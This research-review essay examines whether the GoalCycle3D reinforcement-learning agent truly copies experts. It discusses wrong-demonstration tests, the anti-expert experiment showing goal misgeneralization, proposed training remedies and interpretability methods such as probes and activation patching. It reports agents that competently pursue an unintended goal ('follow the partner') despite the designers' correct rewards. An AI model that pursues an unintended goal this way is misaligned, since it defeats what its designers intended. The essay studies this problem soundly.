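Bhoopchand and colleagues compare trajectories under different conditions to argue that the transmission from expert to agent is causal. The claim covers several things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The 1,000 trials establish that the learner copied the expert's direction. The demonstration varied, both directions were included for each task, and there were no exceptions. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the remaining doubts are not about whether the result was due to chance.

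The claim that the agent copies the whole order rests mainly on the wrong-demonstration plots. Each plot shows a single episode, which can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs. The agent might keep to a wrong route in nearly every episode or in a third of them, and it might give up sooner when the penalties are heavier. The 1,000 trials don't help here because the expert in them always showed a correct order.

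The strength of this evidence also depends on how the team chose the episode. If they plotted the first wrong-demonstration episode they ran, a match favours copying over random choice by the factor of 23 calculated above. If they looked through many and picked the clearest, the evidence is much weaker, because a learner that chose loops at random would have a 64% chance of matching its expert at least once in 24 episodes. Nothing suggests that the team searched in this way, and the halfway-switch plot gives a second example of the agent accepting a wrong route. But the team generated the data for the trajectory plots "on-the-fly" and did not log them, so nobody can go back and count the episodes. Supplementary videos are the only other record of the three episodes in the article.

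The preprint's appendix makes more modest claims than the main text, and four episodes can support them. It presents the plots as "a visual indication" of how faithfully the agent imitates, and the episode without a bot as a qualitative check on whether the agent can solve the task alone.

The team also ran all of these tests on only one network, chosen at a single point in its training. Like 1,000 trials with one bird, 1,000 trials with one network measure that individual's behavior precisely, but another network from the same training procedure might have learned something different, such as to drop a route after three penalties in a row.

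### A memorised path or a memorised order

Even the wrong demonstration doesn't show whether the agent remembered a path over the ground or a sequence of colours, because both memories produce the same behaviour if the spheres stay in place. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose moving the spheres as the expert disappears. An agent that remembers a path should then go to where the spheres used to be, while one that remembers the order should go to the same colours in their new places.

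An agent that has learned the sequence of colours knows more about the game than one that has learned only a path, because the sequence would still be useful in a rearranged world, while the path is useful only in the place where the agent learned it.

A simple version of the test, which moves the spheres to new positions mid-episode, could give an unclear result. The agent's laser sensor does not detect the edge of the world, so in a flat, empty field the spheres are the only landmarks, and moving them would remove the features an agent could use to find its old path. The change would also be new to the agent, because the spheres never move during an episode in training. An agent that wandered after the move might have lost its path, or it might have remembered the order but been unable to cope with the change.

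Swapping spheres between existing positions would avoid the first of these problems. In a five-sphere game, the experimenter could leave one sphere in place, swap its two neighbours on the route with each other, and swap the remaining two with each other, so that all five places still had a sphere. An agent that remembered the path would keep walking the same way round and meet the colours in reverse order, while an agent that remembered the order of the colours would walk the path backwards. Both orders earn full points, so the rewards would again give the agent no reason to prefer either direction, and the direction it took would show what it had remembered.

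Recent simulations give an idea of what to expect when an experimenter removes an expert and changes the task at the same time. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) placed learners in a 10 × 10 grid with walls and four possible reward locations. The learners spent ten episodes with an expert and then ten without it. In one experiment, nothing else changed when the expert left. In another, the rewards at two locations swapped places, and in a third, the learners started from different squares. The team ran each experiment 1,000 times.

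Some of these learners favoured moves that brought them closer to the expert. After the expert left, those that stored only a value for each action in each square did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert, even when nothing in the grid had changed. Learners that also built a map of where each action led kept improving. When the rewards changed places, almost every kind of learner did worse at first, but all those with a map recovered.

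Keßler and colleagues' learners had built-in rules for using the expert and kept updating their stored values after the expert had gone, whereas the GoalCycle3D agent's weights were fixed. The main measures in their simulations were total reward and how closely a learner's stored values and map matched the expert's or the best possible values, not the route it took. The early drop in performance in those simulations is still a reason for caution with GoalCycle3D. A fall in score just after the spheres move would not prove that an agent had memorised a path, because learners with flexible knowledge can also do worse at first. The route it takes, and whether it recovers, would be better evidence. The simulations also included learners that never had an expert, which shows how much of a drop comes from the change itself.

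### A stronger experiment

A fairly specific experiment could address the gaps in the evidence, and most of it would need only tools the GoalCycle3D team already had.

The experimenter would draw the expert's route at random from the 24 loops of a five-sphere game, independently of the rewarded order. A hand-picked wrong loop might be one the agent favours anyway, such as a loop that always goes to the nearest unvisited sphere. Most of the drawn routes would be wrong, and the experimenter could add episodes that use the two loops in which every entry loses a point. A later study scored the same agent beside a partner that always goes the wrong way, but the agent's route cannot be determined from a score alone.

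The expert would leave after 900 steps, and counting would begin only then. The main result would be the proportion of episodes in which the agent's first complete lap matched the demonstrated loop. Later laps would not affect this result, and episodes without a complete lap would count as failures. This would fix an omission in the original percentage, which included only laps that were both complete and correct. The experimenter would also compare the same laps with loops drawn for other episodes in the same world. An agent that ignored its expert should match its own demonstration no more often than it matches those other loops. If the true match rate were 95%, the rate measured over 100 episodes would fall within about four percentage points of it, far above the 4% expected from random choice.

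Later laps would show how long the agent keeps following the wrong route. An agent that stopped after one lap of penalties would be using both the demonstration and its own experience, while one that kept circling until the episode ended would be ignoring its losses. Comparing the four groups of loops would show whether the agent persists longer when the route earns a few points. If it persisted equally long on loops that earn one point per lap and loops that lose five, rewards probably wouldn't explain its persistence.

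The same procedure would then have to be repeated on several independently trained agents, with a match rate calculated for each. Training takes the most computation, but Bhoopchand and colleagues had already trained the full version from ten random starts to test the effect of adaptive difficulty. Running those ten networks through a few hundred more episodes would have shown, without further training, whether the method generally produces agents that copy a wrong route or whether this was particular to the one agent they examined.

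In further episodes, the experimenter would swap the spheres as the expert left, after a correct demonstration in half of them and a wrong one in the other half. In control episodes, the experimenter would make the same swap while the expert was still visible, and the expert would continue in the same colour order in the new layout. This would check whether the agent can cope with moving spheres at all.

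Even then, the agent may be repeating its own movements rather than what it saw, since it walks the route behind its expert during the demonstration. The expert would still be the cause, because without it the agent would not have walked that route. To test whether watching is enough, the experimenter could hold the agent still in view of the spheres for the first 900 steps and release it once the expert had gone.

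## The same agent with a partner that always goes the wrong way

Each of the wrong-demonstration plots shows a single episode, and the wrong route in it may have earned a few points per lap. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a harsher test on the same agent by pairing it with an anti-expert, a scripted partner that always went to a wrong sphere next.

### The anti-expert test

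The team used worlds of 32 × 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, and gave the agent one of three partners: an expert, an anti-expert or a bot that acted at random. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. The expert had appeared and disappeared during training, but in this test the partner stayed visible throughout. The test therefore measures how well the agent follows a partner and doesn't show whether it can recall a wrong route after its expert has left.

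Shah and colleagues present the average scores in a bar chart and describe the main results in words. According to the video page for *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent did about as well as the expert when the two were paired. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent kept following it, lost more and more points, and finished far below a random policy. The agent's input included its own rewards, so it received a signal of every mistake.

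Whether a score is "worse than random" depends on the kind of random behavior. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually score 0 or 1 in this game, according to Shah and colleagues. Those are the scores for entering no sphere or only one. A player that walked from sphere to sphere at random would lose about 0.2 points per sphere, so a score somewhat below zero could come from an agent that merely kept entering spheres.

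A very low score is harder to reach by accident. After a wrong entry, a player choosing at random has an even chance of avoiding the next penalty, so its chance of taking 20 penalties in a row is about one in a million. An agent needs information about the order to lose a point at nearly every sphere, just as it does to gain one. The videos support this conclusion, as they show the agent going where the anti-expert goes. The team picked these episodes at random rather than choosing unusually clear ones.

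Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, notice the penalty, and start exploring for itself. It would not have had to explore much. Five spheres, A to E, form ten pairs, and the rewarded circle A, B, C, D, E uses five of them as its steps. An anti-expert that keeps circling A, C, E, B, D uses the other five, so one lap of penalties rules those out and leaves only the steps of the rewarded circle. In principle, then, an anti-expert on a fixed loop reveals the order as fully as an expert does.

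### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, which Bhoopchand and colleagues call objective misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training, so the agent had no reason to learn one goal rather than the other.

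In the sphere game, the two corresponding goals are "visit the spheres in the right order" and "do what the partner does". The designers rewarded only the first, and they rewarded it correctly. But the expert always followed the right order, so both goals led to the same behavior until an anti-expert replaced the expert.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with what happened when they flipped the same agent's observations vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They call this capability misgeneralization, because the agent could no longer use its skills. The flip also lowered the score less, because a stuck agent's score stays near 0 or 1, while a capable agent that follows an anti-expert keeps walking to the next penalty.

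Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for telling the two failures apart. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if the system is pursuing some reward function R, averaged over the possible reward functions with prior weights η. p_dev is its probability if the system is a "device", a fixed rule *d* that doesn't optimise anything in particular. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the true reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. An agent that steers around obstacles to keep up with its partner would probably meet this definition, but one stuck in a corner probably wouldn't.

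The definition in Shah and colleagues also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn the task with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. It is less clear whether the GoalCycle3D agent meets this condition. It can walk to any sphere, but it failed to find the order in the plotted episode without an expert, its training discouraged it from learning to experiment, and its memory was weaker in large worlds. A short round of extra training beside anti-experts would settle the question. Until then, part of the failure may be that the agent does not know how to work out an order alone. But that would not explain why it kept following the anti-expert, since it could have avoided most of the penalties by staying away from the spheres.

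### Good copying and a bad score

If the agent follows the anti-expert, that is strong evidence that it copies its partner. It is also a serious fault, because the agent is meant to collect points.

The cultural transmission score measures only how closely the agent copies, regardless of whether copying helps it. Suppose the anti-expert scores −20, and the agent scores −20 beside it and 0 alone. The first half of the formula gives ½ × (−20 − 0)/(−20) = 0.5, exactly what a perfect follower of a good expert gets. The two minus signs cancel, so the agent's behavior counts as full transmission even though following the anti-expert lowers its score by 20.

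Flipping the observations would not test copying, because an agent that cannot find its way around will fail to match its partner even if it would otherwise copy it. A wrong demonstration is informative only if the learner still has the skills to follow it.

### Experts that make random mistakes

The Cultural General Intelligence Team had already tested another kind of imperfect expert in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They added random noise to the movements of a bot that knew the right order. The worlds were flat and empty, 23 metres across, with five spheres, and the bot left after 900 steps. The agent had never encountered a noisy expert in training.

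The agent's recall held up at noise levels of up to 30%, and its following at levels of up to 50%. Above 50%, the bot's own behaviour broke down, so there was nothing useful to copy. The team measured all these scores against a noise-free bot, so a lower score at high noise may partly reflect the bot taking longer to get round, as well as the agent copying less well.

Following probably lasts longer because it is easier. A follower only has to track where the bot is now. To recall the route, the agent has to separate the order of the spheres from the detours and remember it.

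Noise tests how well the agent filters out random errors, which tend to cancel out. An anti-expert's errors are consistent and don't cancel out, so it tests whether the agent checks the demonstration against its own rewards. Suppose a noisy bot goes to the right sphere on 70% of its moves and to each of the three other spheres on 10%. (The real noise affected the bot's movements, not its choice of sphere, but the principle is the same.) After ten laps, the right next sphere will usually be the one the bot has visited most often, and more laps make the pattern clearer. An anti-expert on a fixed loop shows a clear but wrong pattern from the first lap, and more laps only repeat the same error.

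The agent's tolerance of noise isn't evidence that it would reject wrong demonstrations. A noisy bot that goes in the right order still leads the agent mostly to points, so the agent never has to choose between following its partner and earning rewards.

### A goal, a habit or misplaced trust

DeepMind's summary of the result, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), describes the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent" (the partner is red). This is a claim about behaviour, since the definition in Shah and colleagues requires only that the network's behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, not that the network contains any representation of a goal.

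Several goals can fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues noticed that their CoinRun agent might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than moving right, and ran further experiments, whose results favoured "move right". In the sphere game, the agent might be staying close to its partner's body, or it might be entering whatever spheres the partner enters. A partner that walked past the spheres without touching them would help to distinguish these two goals, because an agent that only stays close would walk past them too.

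A habit is a simpler explanation. Following earned rewards throughout training, so training strengthened it. The weights no longer change at test time, so penalties can't weaken the habit, and the agent could respond to them only through its memory. Training may also have taught it the wrong response. The expert was always right, so a penalty meant that the agent had strayed from the route and should go back to the expert. Going back to the anti-expert leads to another penalty. The habit would have to be something flexible, such as "head for wherever the partner is going", rather than a fixed series of movements, because the agent kept up with its partner through unfamiliar worlds full of obstacles.

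Goals and habits may not be sharply distinct. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies maze agents trained to pursue objects of a particular colour and shape, some of them in two stages with different objects. It describes the agents' goals using a few hidden variables that change predictably during training, an idea borrowed from psychological models of associative learning. In this view, an agent's "goal" is largely a summary of what its training reinforced.

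A third reading is that the agent was right to trust its partner, given its experience. The preprint suggests that training gave the network an approximately "Bayes-optimal" rule for learning from others. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it as evidence arrives. If every partner in training was nearly perfect, such a learner would have good reason to trust the next one.

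But a learner should lose this kind of trust quickly. Suppose it thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that its partner was an anti-expert. Suppose also that a follower of a good expert is accidentally penalised at 5% of spheres, independently, and a follower of an anti-expert is penalised at nearly all of them. Each penalty would multiply the odds of an anti-expert by about 20, so five in a row, over a single lap, would multiply them by about 3.2 million. The learner should then think its partner about three times as likely to be an anti-expert as not. Only a learner that initially gave the possibility practically no chance would keep following.

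The agent never met a wrong expert in training, so it more or less learned that a partner can be trusted. Trust explains well why training produced an agent that follows everyone. It is a less convincing explanation of how the agent behaves during an episode, because nothing in the results suggests that it follows less as the penalties mount. The explanation that the agent follows out of habit requires the fewest assumptions and fits everything observed so far. An agent trained with both good and bad partners would provide a better test, because it would have had a reason to learn the difference.

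### Training with good and bad experts

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose this kind of training as a way to make agents copy selectively. Shah and colleagues mention the same proposal, but they tested a fix only in CoinRun. When they placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level during training, the agent learned to fetch it from anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

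However, a few bad experts might not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent with the wrong goal can pass training if the situations that reveal it are rare enough. They scale rewards so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible average, this agent can pass when α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the success of the 2% in CoinRun.

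Suppose a share *w* of partners in the sphere game are anti-experts on the all-wrong loop and the rest are experts. An agent that follows all of them earns 5(1 − *w*) − 5*w* = 5(1 − 2*w*) points per lap, which is positive as long as fewer than half the partners are anti-experts. With one anti-expert in ten, it earns 4 points per lap. An agent that soon stopped following each anti-expert would average nearly 4.5, and one that also worked out the right order would approach 5. Selective copying scores only modestly higher, and an agent might take a long time to learn it in training.

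Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing training levels by regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score on the same level. In the sphere game this should favour levels with anti-experts, since the gap is widest when the agent is paired with one. The approach has a theoretical guarantee, and in the team's grid worlds it was more robust than choosing levels at random, though it sometimes failed. The hidden order would complicate it, because even an ideal learner needs time to find out what a player with full information would already know.

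Another approach lets the agent ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a CoinRun agent call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, and its performance improved consistently. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. For an agent paired with an anti-expert, even a late request could save most of an episode if the supervisor is not the anti-expert.

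Cook and colleagues came closest to testing the remedy itself. Their agents learned from oracles, bots with access to hidden information that the team deliberately corrupted. The team did not corrupt the bots' movements, so an oracle could head competently for the wrong target, making its errors more like an anti-expert's than like random jitter. In one task, agents had to guess a hidden sequence of digits, and each new generation could watch the one before. Generations improved less when the training oracles had been too accurate, which Cook and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on others. When the oracles had been too random, agents did not learn to use others at all. In a harder navigation task, the best oracles were more accurate but still imperfect, and the agents' scores usually dipped slightly once they were mostly or entirely alone.

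These results support the idea that flawed experts make agents less dependent. They are weaker evidence that the agents chose whom to copy. In the digit task, each agent saw the whole previous generation sorted by performance, so it could have learned to watch a particular position in the list without judging how well any agent performed. The main results are scores over generations, and the experiments did not include a partner that was always wrong.

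Other, less closely related studies also examine selective copying. Ha and Jeong (2022), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a cooperative game and found that, without being told to, they learned to copy well-performing neighbours and to balance copying with learning alone. The GoalCycle3D agent has a harder problem, because it observes its own reward but not its partner's. It can find out that a partner is bad only by following it and losing points, or by comparing the partner's route with an order it already knows. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) covers the case where other agents are only partly expert. It uses the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The aim is for the learner to identify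 and use whatever expertise the others have without relying on any one of them.

None of these studies trained an agent with a mixture of right and wrong experts and then tested it beside an anti-expert, so the remedy proposed for GoalCycle3D remains a hypothesis. A proper test would also need kinds of wrong expert that the agent had not met in training. An agent trained only with experts and all-wrong loops could learn to follow its partner for one lap and, if every sphere loses it a point, switch to the five steps that the partner never takes. That strategy would work against the anti-expert but fail with a partner that has only two spheres out of place.

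## What the GoalCycle3D agent's memory units show

The GoalCycle3D agent's weights are fixed, so anything it keeps from a demonstration must be in its memory. The team found individual memory units whose activity tracked the expert's presence and the agent's visits to spheres. Neither finding shows where the agent stores the order of spheres it was shown, but a different experiment on the same memory could reveal this.

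### Reading the expert's presence from memory

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Researchers run the network, record its activity, and label each record with the fact. For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the list of activity values and *w*ₖ is a list of learned weights, and it outputs the answer with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's weights. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might derive the fact from other information in the activity, while a weighted sum can succeed only if the activity already represents the fact fairly directly.

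To build the probe in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the team ran each trained agent for 200 episodes, varying the goals and when the expert disappeared. At every step they recorded the output of the agent's 512 memory units and whether the expert was present. They trained the probe on 70% of these records and tested it on the other 30%.

The probe also learned a weight for each memory unit, and the team called a unit a "social neuron" if its weight was above 0.05. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.002 each, and at most 19 units could pass the threshold. The units above the threshold made up more than 90% of the total weight. The 2023 article uses the term only for the unit with the most weight.

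The team compared three agents. The probe's accuracy was low for the agent trained without the attention loss (the extra training signal for predicting the expert's position), and none of that agent's units passed the threshold. Accuracy was high for the agent with the attention loss and for the full agent, which also had adaptive difficulty. In both agents, the activity of the social neurons changed sharply in size or sign when the expert disappeared. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that the attention loss is at least partly responsible for the difference between the agents.

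An extra loss of this kind isn't always necessary. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used only the task reward to train agents to cook soup with partners of varying speed in the game Overcooked. Probes could read a partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They worked best for agents that had trained with many partners and could decide which job the partner did, which suggests that memory holds more about a partner when the information is useful.

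### The goal neuron

The team found the "goal neuron" by looking at how much each unit's activity varied over an episode, without using a probe. In the full agent, unit 123 stood out for its regular rhythm. Its activity jumped when the agent entered a sphere, stayed high while the agent was inside, dipped slightly just before the agent left, and then fell to around zero.

The unit's spikes occurred with or without an expert. They also occurred when the agent re-entered a sphere and earned nothing, so they were not simply a response to reward. When the agent was alone, the spikes were smaller after a penalty or an unrewarded second visit. In an episode with a noisy expert, penalties did not shrink them. The team suggest that the spikes reflect anticipated reward. If so, the expert's presence may keep anticipated reward high despite penalties, which would fit with the agent following a wrong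 route. This evidence comes from a few plotted episodes, and the team did not test whether altering the unit changed the agent's behaviour.

The goal neuron also probably doesn't store the order of the spheres. It responds in much the same way to every sphere, so although its activity can mark each arrival, it can't specify which sphere comes next.

### What the random replacements tested

The team altered the probe's test records in two ways. In one, they replaced the social neurons' activity with random values drawn from a normal distribution that resembled each unit's usual activity. In the other, they kept the social neurons' activity and replaced that of all the other units. As a baseline, they replaced the activity of all 512 units. They report that the social neurons contributed to the probe's accuracy and that their activity alone was enough to predict the expert's presence reliably.

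The team made these changes to the probe's input by altering the records after the episodes were over. Both papers call the changes causal interventions, but the agent never received the random values, so they could not have affected its actions.

The results show which units this probe relied on, but not whether other units contain the same information. Replacing units that hold over 90% of a probe's weight would almost certainly reduce its accuracy in either case. The team could have checked by training a new probe on only the remaining units.

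The probe may have been picking up the current input rather than a memory, since the agent's laser sensor detects other players and so often reveals whether the expert is present. Comparing it with a probe trained on the raw input would show how much the memory adds. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and their probes did far better with the agent's memory than with the raw input.

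Even if the information is in memory, the agent may not use it to choose actions. The memory's output goes to three parts of the network: one chooses actions, one estimates future reward, and one predicts the expert's position for the attention loss. The social neurons might affect only the position prediction.

An experimenter could test this by altering the social neurons while the agent acts. The test would repeat the episode in which a visible expert switched from a correct route to a wrong one and, at the switch, set the social neurons to the values they usually have when the expert is absent. If the agent then left the expert and continued on the correct route, the social neurons would be helping it choose between following the expert and recalling the route.

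### Information that is readable but has little effect

Recent experiments show why the distinction matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a spot in a language model where a probe could easily read how decided the model was about its next action. Pushing the activity there in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with activity from another run produced the other run's action in only 20.8% of cases. *STAGE* (2026) found a similarly weak effect in a robot-control model. Both papers caution that such results don't prove the information is unused, because the experimenters may have changed it in the wrong way.

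Bush and colleagues had much more success with their Sokoban agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Their probes predicted which way the agent would later move onto each square and push each box. The team used the probes' weights to alter the agent's memory during play. In levels built with a short route and a long one, the agent normally took the short route. The team added activity meaning "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

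Altering the last of the network's three layers led the agent to solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random weights of similar size. In levels where a box had a short and a long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The agent's actions changed as the probes predicted. This kind of evidence is missing for the social neurons.

### Copying memory from one run to another

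Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network, the donor, into another, the recipient. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the second prompt but replaces the activity at one layer and position with activity from the first. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied activity was enough to change it.

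In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with agents in 10 × 10 mazes. An agent could see only the squares around it and kept its memory over repeated attempts at the same maze. It usually needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. When the team started it with memory from a run that had already settled on a route, it needed about 50.

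To find which part of the memory mattered, they then identified the patterns of activity that correlated most strongly with the agents' routes. The advantage remained when they randomised everything except these patterns, and disappeared when they randomised only these patterns. The maze agents had found their routes by exploring, without an expert, and were trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. The experiment is still a close precedent because it shows that transplanted memory can supply a route.

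Many such studies measure only success. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested coding agents that were trained by reinforcement learning and save notes in text files. Blanking the notes reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting notes from another task reduced it by 11.5. The agents evidently needed their notes, but a drop in success doesn't show whether the substituted notes steered them towards the other task or merely confused them.

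Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, measured which action simulated robots took after their memory was changed. The robots had to return a block to the tray it came from, when both possible trays were empty and only memory could identify the right one. The team tested two control systems, each with an explicit store of past observations. When they replaced a robot's history with one in which the block came from the other tray, the robot chose the other tray in all 48 runs of each system. When they put back the robot's own history, it succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one system and 47 of 48 with the other.

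In another task, swapping histories changed the robot's movements in all 24 pairs of runs but never changed which tray it chose, so a memory can affect an agent's movements without determining its destination.

### A memory-swap test for GoalCycle3D

The same approach could show where the GoalCycle3D agent stores a demonstrated order. The experimenter would run two episodes in the same five-sphere world, with the expert visiting the spheres in the order A, B, C, D, E in one episode and in reverse in the other. The route should cross itself, because on a simple ring the agent might complete the circuit just by remembering to keep turning left.

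After the expert leaves, the experimenter waits until the agent enters sphere A in each episode, then places the agent at the same spot, at rest and facing the same way. The laser readings and the last reward are then the same in both episodes. The next sphere is B in one episode and E in the other. The experimenter resets the game so that A counts as the first sphere, so B and E are each worth a point. Without the reset, an agent that reversed would lose a point and might turn back because of the penalty.

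The agent first continues with its own memory in each episode. If it reliably goes to B in one and E in the other over repeated runs, the difference must come from memory, because nothing else differs. If it goes the same way in both, that counts against a stored order, and its earlier direction may have depended on its position or momentum instead. The sudden move might also have confused it, so the experimenter should check that it can still complete a circuit.

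Swapping the entire memory at this point would add little. The agent's actions depend only on its weights, its input and its memory, so with the donor's whole memory it would behave as the donor did, apart from chance variation. The useful test copies a chosen set of units *S* and leaves the rest alone:

*m*ᵢ′ = *m*ᵢ(donor) if unit *i* is in *S*, and *m*ᵢ(recipient) otherwise.

Each unit of the agent's LSTM memory carries two values from step to step. The team probed the output *h*, but a cell value *c* holds most of the longer-term information:

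*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ and *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*c*ₜ).

Here *g* is new information, and *f*, *i* and *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the unit keeps, adds and passes on. The experimenter needs to copy both *h* and *c*, because copying only *h* would leave the old *c* in place, which could soon restore the original direction.

The social neurons would be a poor choice for *S*. The expert is absent from both episodes by then, so these units should have similar values and copying them would change little. The experimenter would do better to choose units whose values consistently differ between the two directions when the agent is at the same sphere, selecting them using one set of episodes and testing them on another.

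The experiment needs two controls. The first copies the same units from another run in the recipient's own direction, to test whether copying is itself disruptive. The second copies an equal number of randomly chosen units from the opposite run, to test whether the effect depends on which units are copied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated activity for this reason, and warns that patching can create internal states the network would never normally produce.

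| What the agent does after the copy | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Reverses and completes laps in the donor's direction, but not in the controls | The chosen units carry information that sets the direction |
| Heads for the donor's next sphere, then returns to its own route | The units hold the next move, but probably not the whole route |
| Keeps its own direction | These units are not enough to set the direction; the order may be elsewhere or stored in several places |
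| Changes its speed or path but not its order | The units affect movement, but not the choice of route |
| Stops or wanders | The copy disrupted the agent, so the result is unclear |

If the agent didn't reverse after the copy, that would be only weak evidence against a stored order. Li and colleagues found that their agents' memory returned to its usual cycle after a disturbance, and the GoalCycle3D agent's memory might recover from a partial swap in the same way. To counter this, the experimenter could repeat the copy for several steps, as Bush and colleagues did with some of their changes. If copying even large sets of units failed to reverse the agent, the order would probably be spread across most of the memory.

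A reversal would show where the agent stores the direction, but the agent might store the rest of the order in other units. A test for the whole order could use a donor run in which the expert had shown a wrong loop, such as A, C, E, B, D. If the recipient switched to that loop, the copied units would have supplied much more than a direction.

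## Grid-world agents: dependence on the expert, and a removal that changed nothing

Before GoalCycle3D, researchers had tested the effect of removing the expert on simpler agents that move around a grid one square at a time. Some of these agents stopped exploring once they were alone. In a later study of a larger grid game, hiding the expert made almost no difference. Each result has more than one explanation, and we can't tell them apart from the scores alone.

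### An agent that waited for its expert

Borsa and colleagues put a learner and a scripted expert in a world of two rooms. The goal was in one of eight corners, drawn at random for each episode, and the expert always had its location. The expert helped only because it had this information when the learner didn't. When the learner could see the whole map, including the goal, the expert made no difference to its learning speed or final performance. When the goal was hidden, the learner did no better with the expert than alone for the first part of training, but did better with the expert after that.

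In another version, the learner could see only the squares around it, so it had to keep the expert in view. It learned to find the expert, get close and follow it to the goal. Without further training, it could follow an expert through a new world of nine rooms and reach goals it had never seen.

When the team removed the expert, the agent went to a goal only if one was already in view. Otherwise it waited in the room where it started. Borsa and colleagues conclude that it had not retained the layout of the world because it had never needed to. That is plausible, but an agent that knew the layout and had learned that an expert always turns up would wait too. Retraining the agent without an expert would help distinguish these two explanations. If its weights held the layout, it should learn to reach goals in that world faster than an agent that had followed an expert through different rooms.

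The team ended the agent's dependence on the expert by hiding the expert more and more often. They hid it with probability 0.25 at first, then 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 250,000 training steps at each of the early stages. The agent could then do the task alone. However, it trained without the expert throughout the last stage, so it may have learned to find its way by exploring rather than from the expert.

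### Why an unrewarded demonstration teaches little

The agents in that study were trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and learned to use an expert. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization* (an earlier title of *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*), found that agents trained this way usually fail to learn from experts, and gave a mathematical reason.

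The paper's example is a room with a locked door. An agent must pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. An expert opens the door while a novice watches. The novice has now seen something it would rarely do through random moves, and it ought to learn from it.

A policy-gradient algorithm changes the network's weights θ in the direction

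∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × *R*ₜ, where *R*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

The first factor is the change in the weights that would make the action taken at step *t* more likely. The second, *R*ₜ, is the novice's own discounted reward after that step, and it scales that change. If the novice never reaches the goal in that episode, every *R*ₜ is zero, so every term in the sum is zero and the weights don't change, whatever the novice saw.

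Q-learning, which estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action in each state, has a similar problem. It moves each estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the agent has never earned a reward, all the estimates shrink towards zero. The target for the open door is then 0 + γ × 0 = 0, the same as for a blank wall, so the network can match every target without representing the door.

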